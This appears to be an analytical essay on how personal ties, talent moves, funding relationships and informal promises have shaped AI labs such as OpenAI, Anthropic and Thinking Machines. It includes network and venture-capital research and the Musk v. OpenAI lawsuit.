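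Personal ties probably mattered most in how the move happened. The three had all worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before Thinking Machines, they confronted Murati together, and Zoph could approach OpenAI's chief executive directly. OpenAI already knew how good their work was. It could also weigh the allegations about Zoph against its own experience with him, although a company eager to hire someone has a reason to give him the benefit of the doubt.

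Weng, a Thinking Machines co-founder who had led safety work at OpenAI, also returned to OpenAI in July 2026. In *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, Ramesh (2026) describes her move from the pressure of a startup to a more structured workplace after months of illness. After a short stay at OpenAI, Zoph announced in August that he was joining Google DeepMind, returning to the company where his AI career began, according to 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026).

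The departures hurt Thinking Machines, but the company survived. A third of its team had left by the time Стаценко reported, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, that it was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion. Investors seem to have been backing more than the original group of friends.

### Hiring a team by licensing its technology

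A large company can take over most of a startup's talent without buying the startup. It pays to license the technology and hires the founders and selected staff. The startup continues to exist and its investors receive money, but it loses the people who made it valuable.

Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024. It hired most of Inflection's staff, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of both DeepMind and Inflection, who now runs Microsoft AI. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. It brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer design behind modern language models, who had left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI. Fletcher and Khan call the Google deal an acquisition, but Google licensed the technology and Character.AI remained a separate company.

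The form of the deal changes who decides. Shareholders normally vote on the sale of a company, and competition authorities can review it. With a licence, the startup's board agrees to the contract and each employee decides whether to accept a job. Regulators can still treat such a deal as a merger, as Britain's competition authority did with the Inflection deal in 2024 before clearing it. What happens to the staff may depend heavily on whether the founders want them to come.

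Google already knew Shazeer's work, but his technical record would have attracted any lab that could afford him.

### Two attempts to map the network

Fletcher and Khan drew a graph of about 60 people and 40 organisations, linked by jobs, research collaborations and investments. People and organisations with more links appeared larger. OpenAI was at the centre, with more moves both into and out of it than any other organisation. The founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI after two to four years, and those of Thinking Machines after an average of about three to four.

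The graph is a useful guide to who worked where, but weak evidence that the industry is unusually closed. The study gives no rule for choosing the 60 people. Its general method was to work backwards from today's dominant AI products, which favours the organisations that produced them. A researcher who spent a whole career at a less famous laboratory would be unlikely to appear. The study also does not compare AI with another specialised industry, such as chip design, where a small group of experts might also keep meeting.

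The study also finds that people focused on safety tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while more commercially minded people stayed or returned. Weng's return is at least one exception. Sorting people into these types takes judgement, and knowing where a researcher ended up may influence that judgement.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, using a database of about 535 million employment records. They classified a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They then counted moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, treating a move as an AI move if the person left an AI-related job.

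AI hiring became more concentrated, approaching the level for other workers. The tenth of companies that received the most AI workers accounted for 56% of AI workers' moves in 2010 and 73% in 2022, while the figure for other workers stayed near 83%. In the United States, a company that had already hired twice as many AI workers as another attracted slightly more than twice as many new ones. For other workers, the advantage was slightly less than double.

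The leading group nevertheless kept changing. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies. Among American companies in the top tenth for AI, about 73% were still there a year later, compared with about 91% for other kinds of work. A higher rank was also associated with a higher company valuation the next year, but the researchers note that good prospects may attract workers and investors at the same time.

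These findings do not cover the network around OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was a listed company in those years. The study also counts each corporate group as one firm, so it leaves out moves from Google Brain to DeepMind. Three friends who resign together look the same in the data as three strangers who happen to leave in the same year. To study group moves, researchers would need to know who had worked on the same team and when each person decided to leave.

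### When a connection gives someone power

Having many contacts does not by itself make someone influential. A broker connects people or groups that are not otherwise connected, and can pass information between them, introduce them or keep them apart. Karnofsky did some of this in 2016. Brockman became interested in effective altruism through him. The movement took the dangers of advanced AI seriously before most of the technology industry did.

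The sociologist Ronald Burt devised a measure called constraint to show how little room a person has to act as a broker. For person i, it is:

c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here p_ij is the share of i's ties that go to contact j. The second part adds i's indirect connections to j through another contact, q, who also knows j. Squaring and adding the results gives a high score to someone whose contacts are all connected to one another.

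Suppose an investor knows three researchers equally well, each at a different lab. If the researchers don't know one another, there are no indirect connections, and each contributes (1/3)², or 1/9, to the investor's constraint. The total is 3 × 1/9 = 0.33.

If all three researchers used to work together and still talk, each has three ties, one to the investor and one to each of the other two. The investor's direct share with each researcher is still 1/3, but the two indirect routes through the other researchers add 1/9 each, for a total of 5/9. The investor's constraint is then 3 × (5/9)² = 0.93. If only two of the three know each other, it is 0.61.

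On a chart of companies, the investor links three rivals in every case. But when the researchers are old colleagues, they can check what the investor tells them with each other, so they have little need of a go-between. Fletcher and Khan's method of drawing people with more connections as larger dots would miss this difference, because the investor's dot would be the same size each time. Shared careers may therefore make AI leaders easier to reach while making it harder for any one go-between to control what they hear.

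A falling-out can reverse this. If two of the researchers stop speaking, someone they both still trust becomes more valuable. The formula doesn't account for the break unless whoever collects the data removes the old tie, and job histories still show two people as former colleagues long after they become enemies.

### Whether the freedom to leave spreads power

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that skilled researchers have unusual power because labs cannot easily replace them. They can refuse projects, demand better oversight or start a competitor. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave during the November 2023 crisis. The essay also compares today's founders with the eight employees who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to start Fairchild Semiconductor and helped create Silicon Valley.

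People who left AI labs have founded new ones. If Dario Amodei's group had been unable to leave OpenAI, its members would have had to persuade Sam Altman, defer to him or stop working on frontier models. Instead they gained formal control of Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI.

But this power is unevenly distributed. A few people can raise a billion dollars on their reputations, while most employees can only move to another existing lab. New labs also need chips and cash that larger companies control, which helps explain why several founders soon went to Meta or back to OpenAI. As the Brookings essay concedes, executives still control training budgets, and someone else usually replaces a researcher who resigns.

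*OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. According to the report, some employees at the two labs feared that internal systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and suspected that their leaders cared more about winning the race. Some wanted all new model training to stop, which moving to a competitor would do little to achieve.

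Resigning can give an employee a public voice. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported that the announcement drew 159 million views. But someone who resigns can no longer argue inside the company, and the colleagues who remain may be more inclined to agree with its leaders. Employees' moves between companies seem to have spread power among the companies more than within them. These moves gave Altman powerful competitors but also removed some of his strongest critics from OpenAI.

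Anthropic may have a milder form of the same problem. Zarkesh, who joined the company in 2024 and led a research infrastructure team, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that few people leave. Zarkesh believes that the company selects for altruistic people, including its leaders, but that their confidence in its good intentions makes it easier to justify compromises to keep up with competitors. Zarkesh's doubts grew much stronger after leaving, through hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. One former employee's experience cannot show what the rest of the staff think, but it suggests why a company of sincere people who trust one another might still benefit from hearing more often from outsiders.

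## How personal trust steers early money

Researchers who leave a lab to start their own need money long before they have anything to sell. Funders have no revenue to inspect, so they decide mostly based on who the founders are. Former colleagues usually know this best, so funders rely on their own experience of the founders or ask friends who have worked with them.

Founders with personal ties to a funder get a hearing that strangers might not. An equally good team without connections can miss out on funding even if nobody meant to favour a friend.

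Early funders often receive shares or a board seat. These carry formal rights that a funder can keep after the friendship behind the deal ends.

### What studies of venture capital have measured

Venture capital firms raise money from institutions and use it to buy shares in young companies. Several firms often invest in a company together. They make most of their profit when the company lists on a stock exchange or is sold, which investors call an exit.

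Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu (2004), in *Who You Know Matters*, a draft of a study they published in 2007, tested whether well-connected firms do better. They used records of American venture capital from 1980 to 2003 and counted two firms as connected if both had invested in the same company within a five-year period. One of their five measures gives a firm more credit for partners who are themselves well connected:

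c_i = a Σ_j A_ij c_j

Here c_i is firm i's score, A_ij is 1 if firms i and j have invested together and 0 if they haven't, and a is a constant that gives the equations a solution. A firm with one very well-connected partner can outscore a firm with two poorly connected ones.

The average fund exited 34.2% of its companies. Firms that were one standard deviation better connected had exit rates about two percentage points higher, and among Californian firms the gap was about five points. A company's chance of surviving its first funding round rose from 66.8% to 72.4% with a better-connected lead investor.

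Hochberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why connections help investors. Firms that share good deals expect invitations in return, and asking whether another firm would invest provides a second opinion. Contacts can also help a young company find customers and later funding. The researchers compared earlier connections with later results, so those results could not have created the connections. They also adjusted for experience and past performance. Even so, an investor with unusually good judgement might both attract partners and pick better companies, which would make connections look more useful than they are.

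Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2012), in *The Cost of Friendship*, studied individual investors instead of firms, using data on 3,510 venture capitalists and 11,895 companies from 1975 to 2003. They compared the partner an investor chose for a deal with others the investor could have chosen. Two people who had graduated from the same university were 20.5% more likely to invest together, and two members of the same ethnic minority were 22.8% more likely. Former colleagues also invested together more often.

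These pairs got worse results. The chance of a successful exit was 18% lower if the two investors had once worked for the same employer, 22% lower if they had attended the same undergraduate school, and 25% lower if they belonged to the same ethnic minority. Similar ability had the opposite effect. One investor with a degree from a top university raised a company's chance of going public by 9%, and a second raised it by a further 11%.

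Gompers and colleagues found some sign that friends accept poor deals for the pleasure of working together, but they attribute most of the cost to bad decisions after the investment. In the published version of the study, Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016) add that the harm was greatest in early-stage investments, which is also when funders have the least to judge besides the people involved.

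Having many contacts can help even if working with similar people hurts. Suppose three investors must decide whether to replace a failing chief executive, and each judges such cases correctly 70% of the time. If their judgements are independent, the majority will be right about 78% of the time, but if they share the same assumptions and always agree, it will be right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single investor. A well-connected investor has more opinions to draw on, but loses much of the benefit by asking only old friends.

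Later research broadly fits this explanation. Du and Hellmann, in *Getting Tired of Your Friends*, studied the 50 leading American venture capital firms and found that deeper relationships between investors led to worse exits, especially for less central firms. Buchner, Helbing and colleagues (2023) used data from 1985 to 2017 and found that investing with partners improved performance, but repeatedly choosing the same partners reduced it.

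These four studies examined ties between investors, not what happens when an investor backs a founder who is a friend. They also judged success by financial results, whereas a donor who wants to make AI safer could be content with a lab that never earns a profit. The studies make it plausible that trust brings good opportunities and weakens later scrutiny, but they cannot show that either happened at a particular lab.

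### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit little more than a year old. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation run by Holden Karnofsky, recommended giving it $10 million a year for three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). Open Philanthropy received no shares, but Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

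The money was for OpenAI's general use, but Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. He expected to argue for more research on making AI systems do what people intend, and for closer study of future policy problems. The visits would give him more chances to persuade people than board meetings alone.

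Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties at the end of its explanation. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who joined OpenAI the following year. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

Open Philanthropy had the formal right to choose its grants, and OpenAI's directors could decide whom to add to their board. A funder worried about advanced AI also had good reasons to choose OpenAI even without any friendship. Open Philanthropy wanted to be closely involved with a company or non-profit that was trying to build very powerful AI and employed leading researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified, and DeepMind already had a rich owner, Google.

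Open Philanthropy also explained the grant's size. It expected that, if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risks. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. This reasoning could justify the same grant to a lab run by strangers.

Still, there is direct evidence that personal ties were part of the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that existing "informal relationships" between its staff and OpenAI's would help them communicate. It also relied largely on its technical advisers' views to judge which labs were most important, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It did not say whether it had asked those two about their own employer. Readers could not have raised that question if Open Philanthropy had published only the amount of the grant.

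OpenAI's dependence on Open Philanthropy's money explains the board seat less well than it might seem to. Open Philanthropy avoided providing too much of any organisation's budget, partly because a dependent organisation might answer mainly to its funder. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other large sources of money, including Elon Musk's donations.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI must have wanted something besides money, because it did not depend on the grant. He thought it wanted the endorsement of Open Philanthropy, a leading supporter of AI safety work, and that each organisation made the other look more credible. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His argument has some support, since Open Philanthropy did hope to raise the standing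 of safety research by working with a leading lab. But $10 million a year could be useful to a young non-profit even if it had other donors.

A commenter in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* remembered a more casual arrangement, in which Sam Altman invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal. The commenter added that very young organisations normally offer board seats to major funders. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first approached it about paying for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger grant. OpenAI's staff reviewed that account before publication, so it deserves more weight than a commenter's memory, although Altman could have been relaxed about the offer once talks were under way.

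### Karnofsky's move from OpenAI's board to Anthropic

Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021. He therefore stayed longer than the three years the grant covered. By 2021 his wife and brother-in-law were running Anthropic, which would have been a strong reason to leave even if he got along very well with OpenAI's other directors.

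Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. Answering that would require knowing what the board would have done with someone else in Karnofsky's seat. He may have influenced discussions without changing any votes, or supported decisions the other directors would have made anyway. Anthropic's founders left over safety and other disagreements, but that doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI might have paid even less attention to safety without him.

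Anthropic hired Karnofsky as a member of its technical staff in January 2025 without announcing it. He reported to Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing risks from powerful models. Mathews and Goldman learned of this work from two anonymous sources, and Anthropic confirmed it.

He had spent years funding AI safety research and had been a director of a leading lab, so a company of strangers might also have wanted to hire him. His family ties make it hard to tell how much those qualifications mattered. Whatever led to the hire, the ties also raise a concern about his independence. The policy can require Anthropic to delay a profitable model, and someone with two close relatives at the top of the company may find it harder to insist on a delay, though those relatives may also take his warnings more seriously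 than a stranger's. He reported to Kaplan, which separated him from his wife on the organisation chart, but Kaplan had founded the company with her.

### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic had no commercial product when it announced its first large funding round in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on threats to human survival, led the $124 million round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. He had founded Open Philanthropy with Cari Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

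Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million the next year. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a short profile for investors, lists both Tallinn and Bankman-Fried among the company's notable backers. Bankman-Fried had also supported several efforts to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Like Karnofsky and Moskovitz, he was closely associated with effective altruism, which by then connected many people who worried about AI with many who could fund work on it.

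FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing its customers billions of dollars. Its bankruptcy managers later sold its Anthropic shares for $884 million to help repay them, so a sympathetic funder's stake went to whoever would pay for it. Founders who choose early investors for their beliefs cannot be sure those investors will keep their shares.

In May 2026 Semafor noted reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had been an early investor in Anthropic. Dario Amodei reportedly considers Hassabis a role model. Mutual respect may have contributed to the investment, but without its size or date, it is hard to tell whether it was a gesture of support or a major part of Hassabis's wealth.

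If the report is correct, Hassabis stood to gain if a competitor succeeded. But he would have had little formal power at Anthropic, since an ordinary shareholder cannot outvote its founders. His employer is also a much larger investor in Anthropic, which makes it hard to attribute any cooperation between the labs to his own stake. No public evidence shows that the reported investment affected a decision at either lab.

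### Friends or people with the same beliefs

Perhaps these funders were backing a shared view of AI risk, and the friendships were incidental. Anyone who believed AI could be extremely dangerous and that safety-minded people should build it first would have found few labs to support. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned", meaning they seemed to care about the same goals.

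Open Philanthropy had objected to OpenAI's leaders' emphasis on distributing AI widely, because keeping some discoveries secret might prove safer. By 2017 OpenAI had published statements closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement. This change should have mattered less if friendship alone had been driving the grant, but friends may also have helped the two organisations resolve the disagreement.

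A comparison with organisations that shared the belief but lacked the ties would help. DeepMind is a poor comparison because it did not need a grant. The groups that received smaller grants from Open Philanthropy worked more directly on AI risk than OpenAI did, which might suggest that shared beliefs were not enough to attract a very large grant. But Open Philanthropy had a separate reason to favour OpenAI, which, unlike most of those groups, was building advanced AI.

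Tallinn's record supports the shared-belief explanation for Anthropic, since he had also invested early in DeepMind, another company whose founders took the dangers of AI seriously. Moskovitz's investment is less useful for telling the explanations apart. He backed Anthropic after several of the people closest to Karnofsky had left OpenAI over safety and other disputes, and a funder following either friends or beliefs would have done the same.

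Bankman-Fried may have wanted to make money as well as reduce the dangers of AI. The shares FTX bought sold for about 77% more than it had paid, and an investor with no interest in AI safety could have wanted the same stake.

These people's beliefs seem to best explain why they wanted to fund an AI lab at all. Personal ties probably mattered more in deciding which founders they trusted and how closely they worked with them. The evidence for this is fairly strong for Open Philanthropy's grant, because the funder listed its relationships and described them as useful. The evidence for Anthropic's first investors is mostly circumstantial. A record of the teams those investors rejected would be better evidence than another list of their friends, especially if it included a safety-minded group with a good plan and no connections.

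Some of the agreement between funders and founders may have come from personal contact. Greg Brockman, for example, became interested in effective altruism through Karnofsky.

### From personal trust to contracts

By 2026 investors could judge Anthropic by its sales. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. Large asset managers, government investment funds and memory-chip makers also took part.

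Anthropic named Situational Awareness LP and 17 other firms as significant investors in a funding round. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the fund. His time at OpenAI may have given him useful contacts and a better understanding of the technology, and some of his former colleagues had moved to Anthropic. But many investors without that background bought shares in the same round, so his background isn't needed to explain the investment.

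Anthropic's public share offering in November raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest stock market debut ever, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Buyers could read a long legal filing about the company's finances and control, and did not need to know a founder, either directly or through a friend.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same time. Five of the seven already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to Zinner. Their new shares carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. If sold to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert into voting shares, as Anthropic explained in its filing, but the founders would still hold their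 majority.

Without votes, the suppliers have to protect their interests mainly through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes several of these contracts, and Zinner reports how the November sale changed two of them.

| Supplier | Shares bought in November | Further financing | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $1 billion | Up to $42 billion in loans, under an agreement from March | Anthropic can use the loans only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment |
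| Google | About $10 billion | Up to $10 billion | Google can tie funding to revenue targets, which the public version of the contract omits |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion | Anthropic must receive and put into use set amounts of AMD's chips |

Broadcom's agreement raises the interest rate on new loans if the relationship breaks down. The rate is normally 9% a year, but it is 13% for loans issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Interest is added to the debt each quarter instead of being paid in cash, so after a year $1 billion would grow to about $1.093 billion at the normal rate and about $1.136 billion at the higher one. A donor who loses faith in a founder usually has no such remedy and can only complain or stop giving.

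Contracts also determine who votes some charities' shares. Rijo reports that two irrevocable agreements give Dario Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders, so he keeps those votes even if a charity comes to disagree with him or loses confidence in him.

The contracts make personal trust less necessary, but they may also make Anthropic more dependent on its suppliers. Broadcom rents equipment to Anthropic, lends it money to pay the rent and owns some of its shares, so trouble in one part of this relationship could quickly affect the others.

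Researchers can trace many of these business links from public documents. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to collect more than 13,000 documents and identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They recorded investments, supply deals and partnerships, including circular arrangements in which money eventually returns to the company that invested it.

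Their map cannot show how much personal trust mattered in the early years. It covers organisations rather than people, and it misses private deals that no public document describes. Its documents begin in November 2022, after Open Philanthropy's grant and Anthropic's first funding rounds. A researcher who used only this map could easily conclude that the industry had always relied on large commercial contracts.

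New labs still raise money mainly on their founders' reputations. Thinking Machines raised its first $2 billion within months of opening, largely because investors believed in Mira Murati and the colleagues she had brought from OpenAI. Three of the founding team later went back to OpenAI. Investors could check the founders' records before investing, but no ordinary funding contract could have prevented those departures.

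## Promises without contracts at OpenAI and DeepMind

People who found an organisation together make many promises that no court would enforce. One founder may agree to keep donating, another to stay for several years, and all may agree to consult one another before a major change. Economists call such a promise a relational contract when both sides keep it because they value the continuing relationship.

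Baker, Gibbons and Murphy worked out when these promises hold in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). In their model, a supplier makes goods for a buyer, who promises a bonus for high quality. Both can see the quality, but a court could not verify it, so the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay the bonus. The supplier would then never rely on the buyer's word again. The buyer pays only if keeping the supplier's trust is worth at least as much as the bonus.

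In simplified form, a promise holds if:

G ≤ V / r

G is the one-off gain from breaking the promise, and V is how much more the relationship is worth each year than the best alternative. The discount rate, r, reflects how much less people value money that arrives a year later. A payment of V every year forever, starting next year, is worth V / r today. In the full model, G is the sum of both parties' gains from breaking the promise, because a fixed payment between them can compensate whichever one has more reason to cheat.

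Suppose a small non-profit lab has promised a donor never to sell its technology, and the donor's support is worth $10 million a year more to the lab than the best alternative. At a discount rate of 10%, the relationship is worth $100 million today, so the lab has good reason to turn down an offer of $30 million. If the technology later becomes worth $2 billion, the lab will probably break its promise, even if nobody there has become less honest. The donor's support would have to be worth $200 million a year more than the best alternative to prevent the sale.

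The promise can also fail without a larger offer. If a second donor could replace most of the money, so the first adds only $2 million a year, the relationship supports promises worth up to $20 million. If the lab doubts that the donor will stay and therefore uses a 25% discount rate, the original $100 million limit falls to $40 million.

People also keep promises out of conscience or friendship, or because others would hear about a betrayal, so a promise can hold under larger temptations than the formula implies. The formula is more useful for identifying what strains a promise than for predicting when someone will break it.

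A written contract is not always a practical substitute for an informal promise, because it has to describe in advance something that a judge can check later. Few judges would want to decide whether a lab was developing AI for humanity's benefit. Baker and colleagues note that even the 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers left important gaps, which informal agreements filled. But they also point out that an informal promise often needs to be clear to work, and OpenAI's founders still disagree about whether they made the most important one.

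### OpenAI's founders, 2015 to 2018

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI was then purely a non-profit, so he received no shares. He later said he had given the money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had no conditions, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

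OpenAI soon needed much more computing power. In August and September 2017, Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed ways to pay for it, including a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who took part in many of these conversations, testified that the founders considered a wide range of ideas, some of them crazy, and that the four never all agreed on any of them (Local News Matters, 2026).

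One plan would have given Musk a majority stake in the new company and nearly complete control over its operations. He would have filled four of 12 board seats and the other three founders one each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk told jurors he had intended his majority to shrink quickly. The other founders would have had to trust him on that unless they agreed on a binding schedule.

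Altman testified that Musk's attempts to gain more control had worried him. He said OpenAI was founded partly on the belief that no single person should control AI with broadly human-level abilities, "no matter how good their intents are". His objection may have been sincere, but he also had a personal interest in the outcome, since he and Musk both wanted to be chief executive.

Musk wanted firmer promises from the others too. He proposed that Brockman and Sutskever commit to staying for two years and not recruiting OpenAI's employees after they left. They never agreed. Each side was now asking for protection against the other, which suggests that the founders' trust was failing before anyone left.

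Musk also proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and the others refused. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018, publicly citing a possible conflict with Tesla's own work on AI. Zilis called his departure a "weird halfway breakup". The remaining founders kept the non-profit but still wanted to create a company that could take investors' money.

Musk's position at Tesla gave him a better alternative to the partnership than most donors have. OpenAI's lawyers showed the jury emails in which he considered hiring several OpenAI employees for Tesla. Some messages appeared to show he had tried to recruit them while still on OpenAI's board, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI presented this as a scheme to build a rival lab. The recruiting would also fit a founder who had lost confidence in his partners and was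 preparing to work without them.

Each side accused the other of breaking its word. Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned us, not come through on his promises" and left OpenAI in a very difficult position. Musk said he had stopped donating because of deceptive conduct.

Money alone could have given the other founders a strong reason to break a promise to remain a non-profit. Even if they had expected Musk to give another $38 million every year forever, those gifts would have been worth $380 million at a discount rate of 10%. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, nearly 80 times as much. This comparison overstates the temptation in 2018, when nobody could know that OpenAI would become so valuable. But once Musk had stopped giving, the others had little left to lose by disappointing him, so any promise they had made depended on their consciences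 and the law.

The evidence for a simple promise never to create a for-profit company is weak. Zilis agreed under cross-examination that she knew of no such promise. Other documents showed that Musk knew about the for-profit subsidiary OpenAI set up after he left and considered investing in it. He declined but said he was "supportive in spirit". His objection makes more sense as a complaint about how far OpenAI later went, especially in its dealings with Microsoft, than about any profit at all.

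### Shivon Zilis between the two sides

Zilis was well placed to act as a broker when the founders fell out. In OpenAI's early days, Brockman had offered her the job of chief operating officer. She thought an organisation without products did not need one, so she advised it unpaid for 10 hours a week instead. She met Musk at OpenAI and later worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink. During the 2017 talks, she often told Musk and Sam Teller, another of his employees, what the other founders had said to her.

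After Musk left the board, Zilis asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly to keep information flowing" or start to distance herself from OpenAI's founders. He told her to stay close. The exchange is strong evidence that she passed him information with his encouragement. It is little evidence of how she acted as a director, because she joined OpenAI's board only in 2020.

Altman invited her to join. Her experience as an AI investor and her years of advising OpenAI could explain the invitation, but her link to Musk may also have been useful to him. According to messages disclosed in the lawsuit, he asked her in February 2023 whether he should praise Musk publicly, so he was also using her to manage the relationship with Musk.

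Zilis testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk after she joined the board. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that trial evidence indicated she had effectively been a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until he started his own AI company in 2023. Both accounts could be accurate if she carried messages between them but kept board business to herself. Her denial deserves some caution because OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly challenged her answers by comparing them with her earlier sworn deposition.

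Zilis also had children with Musk, which her fellow directors did not know for part of her term. They have four, the eldest of whom are twins born in 2021. The two had agreed to keep his paternity confidential. Zilis told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet told her it was about to report it. The board considered whether she should remain a director and decided that she could.

For about a year, the board had therefore lacked a fact it needed to assess her independence fairly. Its later decision to keep her is easier to understand, because the directors already had reason to consider her ties to Musk, and he had not yet launched a competing lab. By removing her, OpenAI would also have lost a connection that Altman still found useful several months later.

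One of Zilis's votes weakens the idea that she simply represented Musk on the board. In 2023 she approved a contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's technology. Musk later said that deal was when the other founders "stole the charity". Either Zilis voted against Musk's wishes, or he did not make his objection clear to her at the time.

OpenAI alleged that, while still a director, she knew before the public did that Musk was planning a competitor. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* describes a text to a friend in which she said she had to leave the board because of his "effort". Leaving would be a normal response to such a conflict, but how long she had known about his plans matters too. A director who learns early that someone close to her is building a rival may have to stay out of many discussions, even if she never repeats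 what was said in them.

Zilis joined Musk's lawsuit as a plaintiff in November 2024, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). She withdrew before the trial, but both sides still wanted to question her.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

When Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, he had no vote at OpenAI and owned none of it. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use money or property for a particular charitable purpose. If he had succeeded, a court could have enforced what had been at most an understanding among the founders.

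At trial, Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken this trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk wanted the damages to go to charity and the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman off the board. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to gain control and now owned a competitor.

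In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's case continued. She wrote that the central question, whether a charitable trust existed, "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also pointed to evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. OpenAI later asked her to rule in its favour without a trial, but she sent the case to a jury.

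In May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The American Bazaar lists the cut-off dates:

| Claim | Cut-off date |
|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2022 |
| Microsoft's alleged assistance | 14 November 2021 |

The first two dates fall three and two years before Musk's original federal complaint, and the third falls three years before his amended complaint of November 2024. OpenAI argued that any harm he could sue over had happened before these dates, and the jurors agreed. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

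On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it or unjustly enriched themselves. Nor did they accept OpenAI's argument that it had made no lasting promise.

Musk maintained that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and wrote that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he argued the outcome set a precedent for looting charities. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

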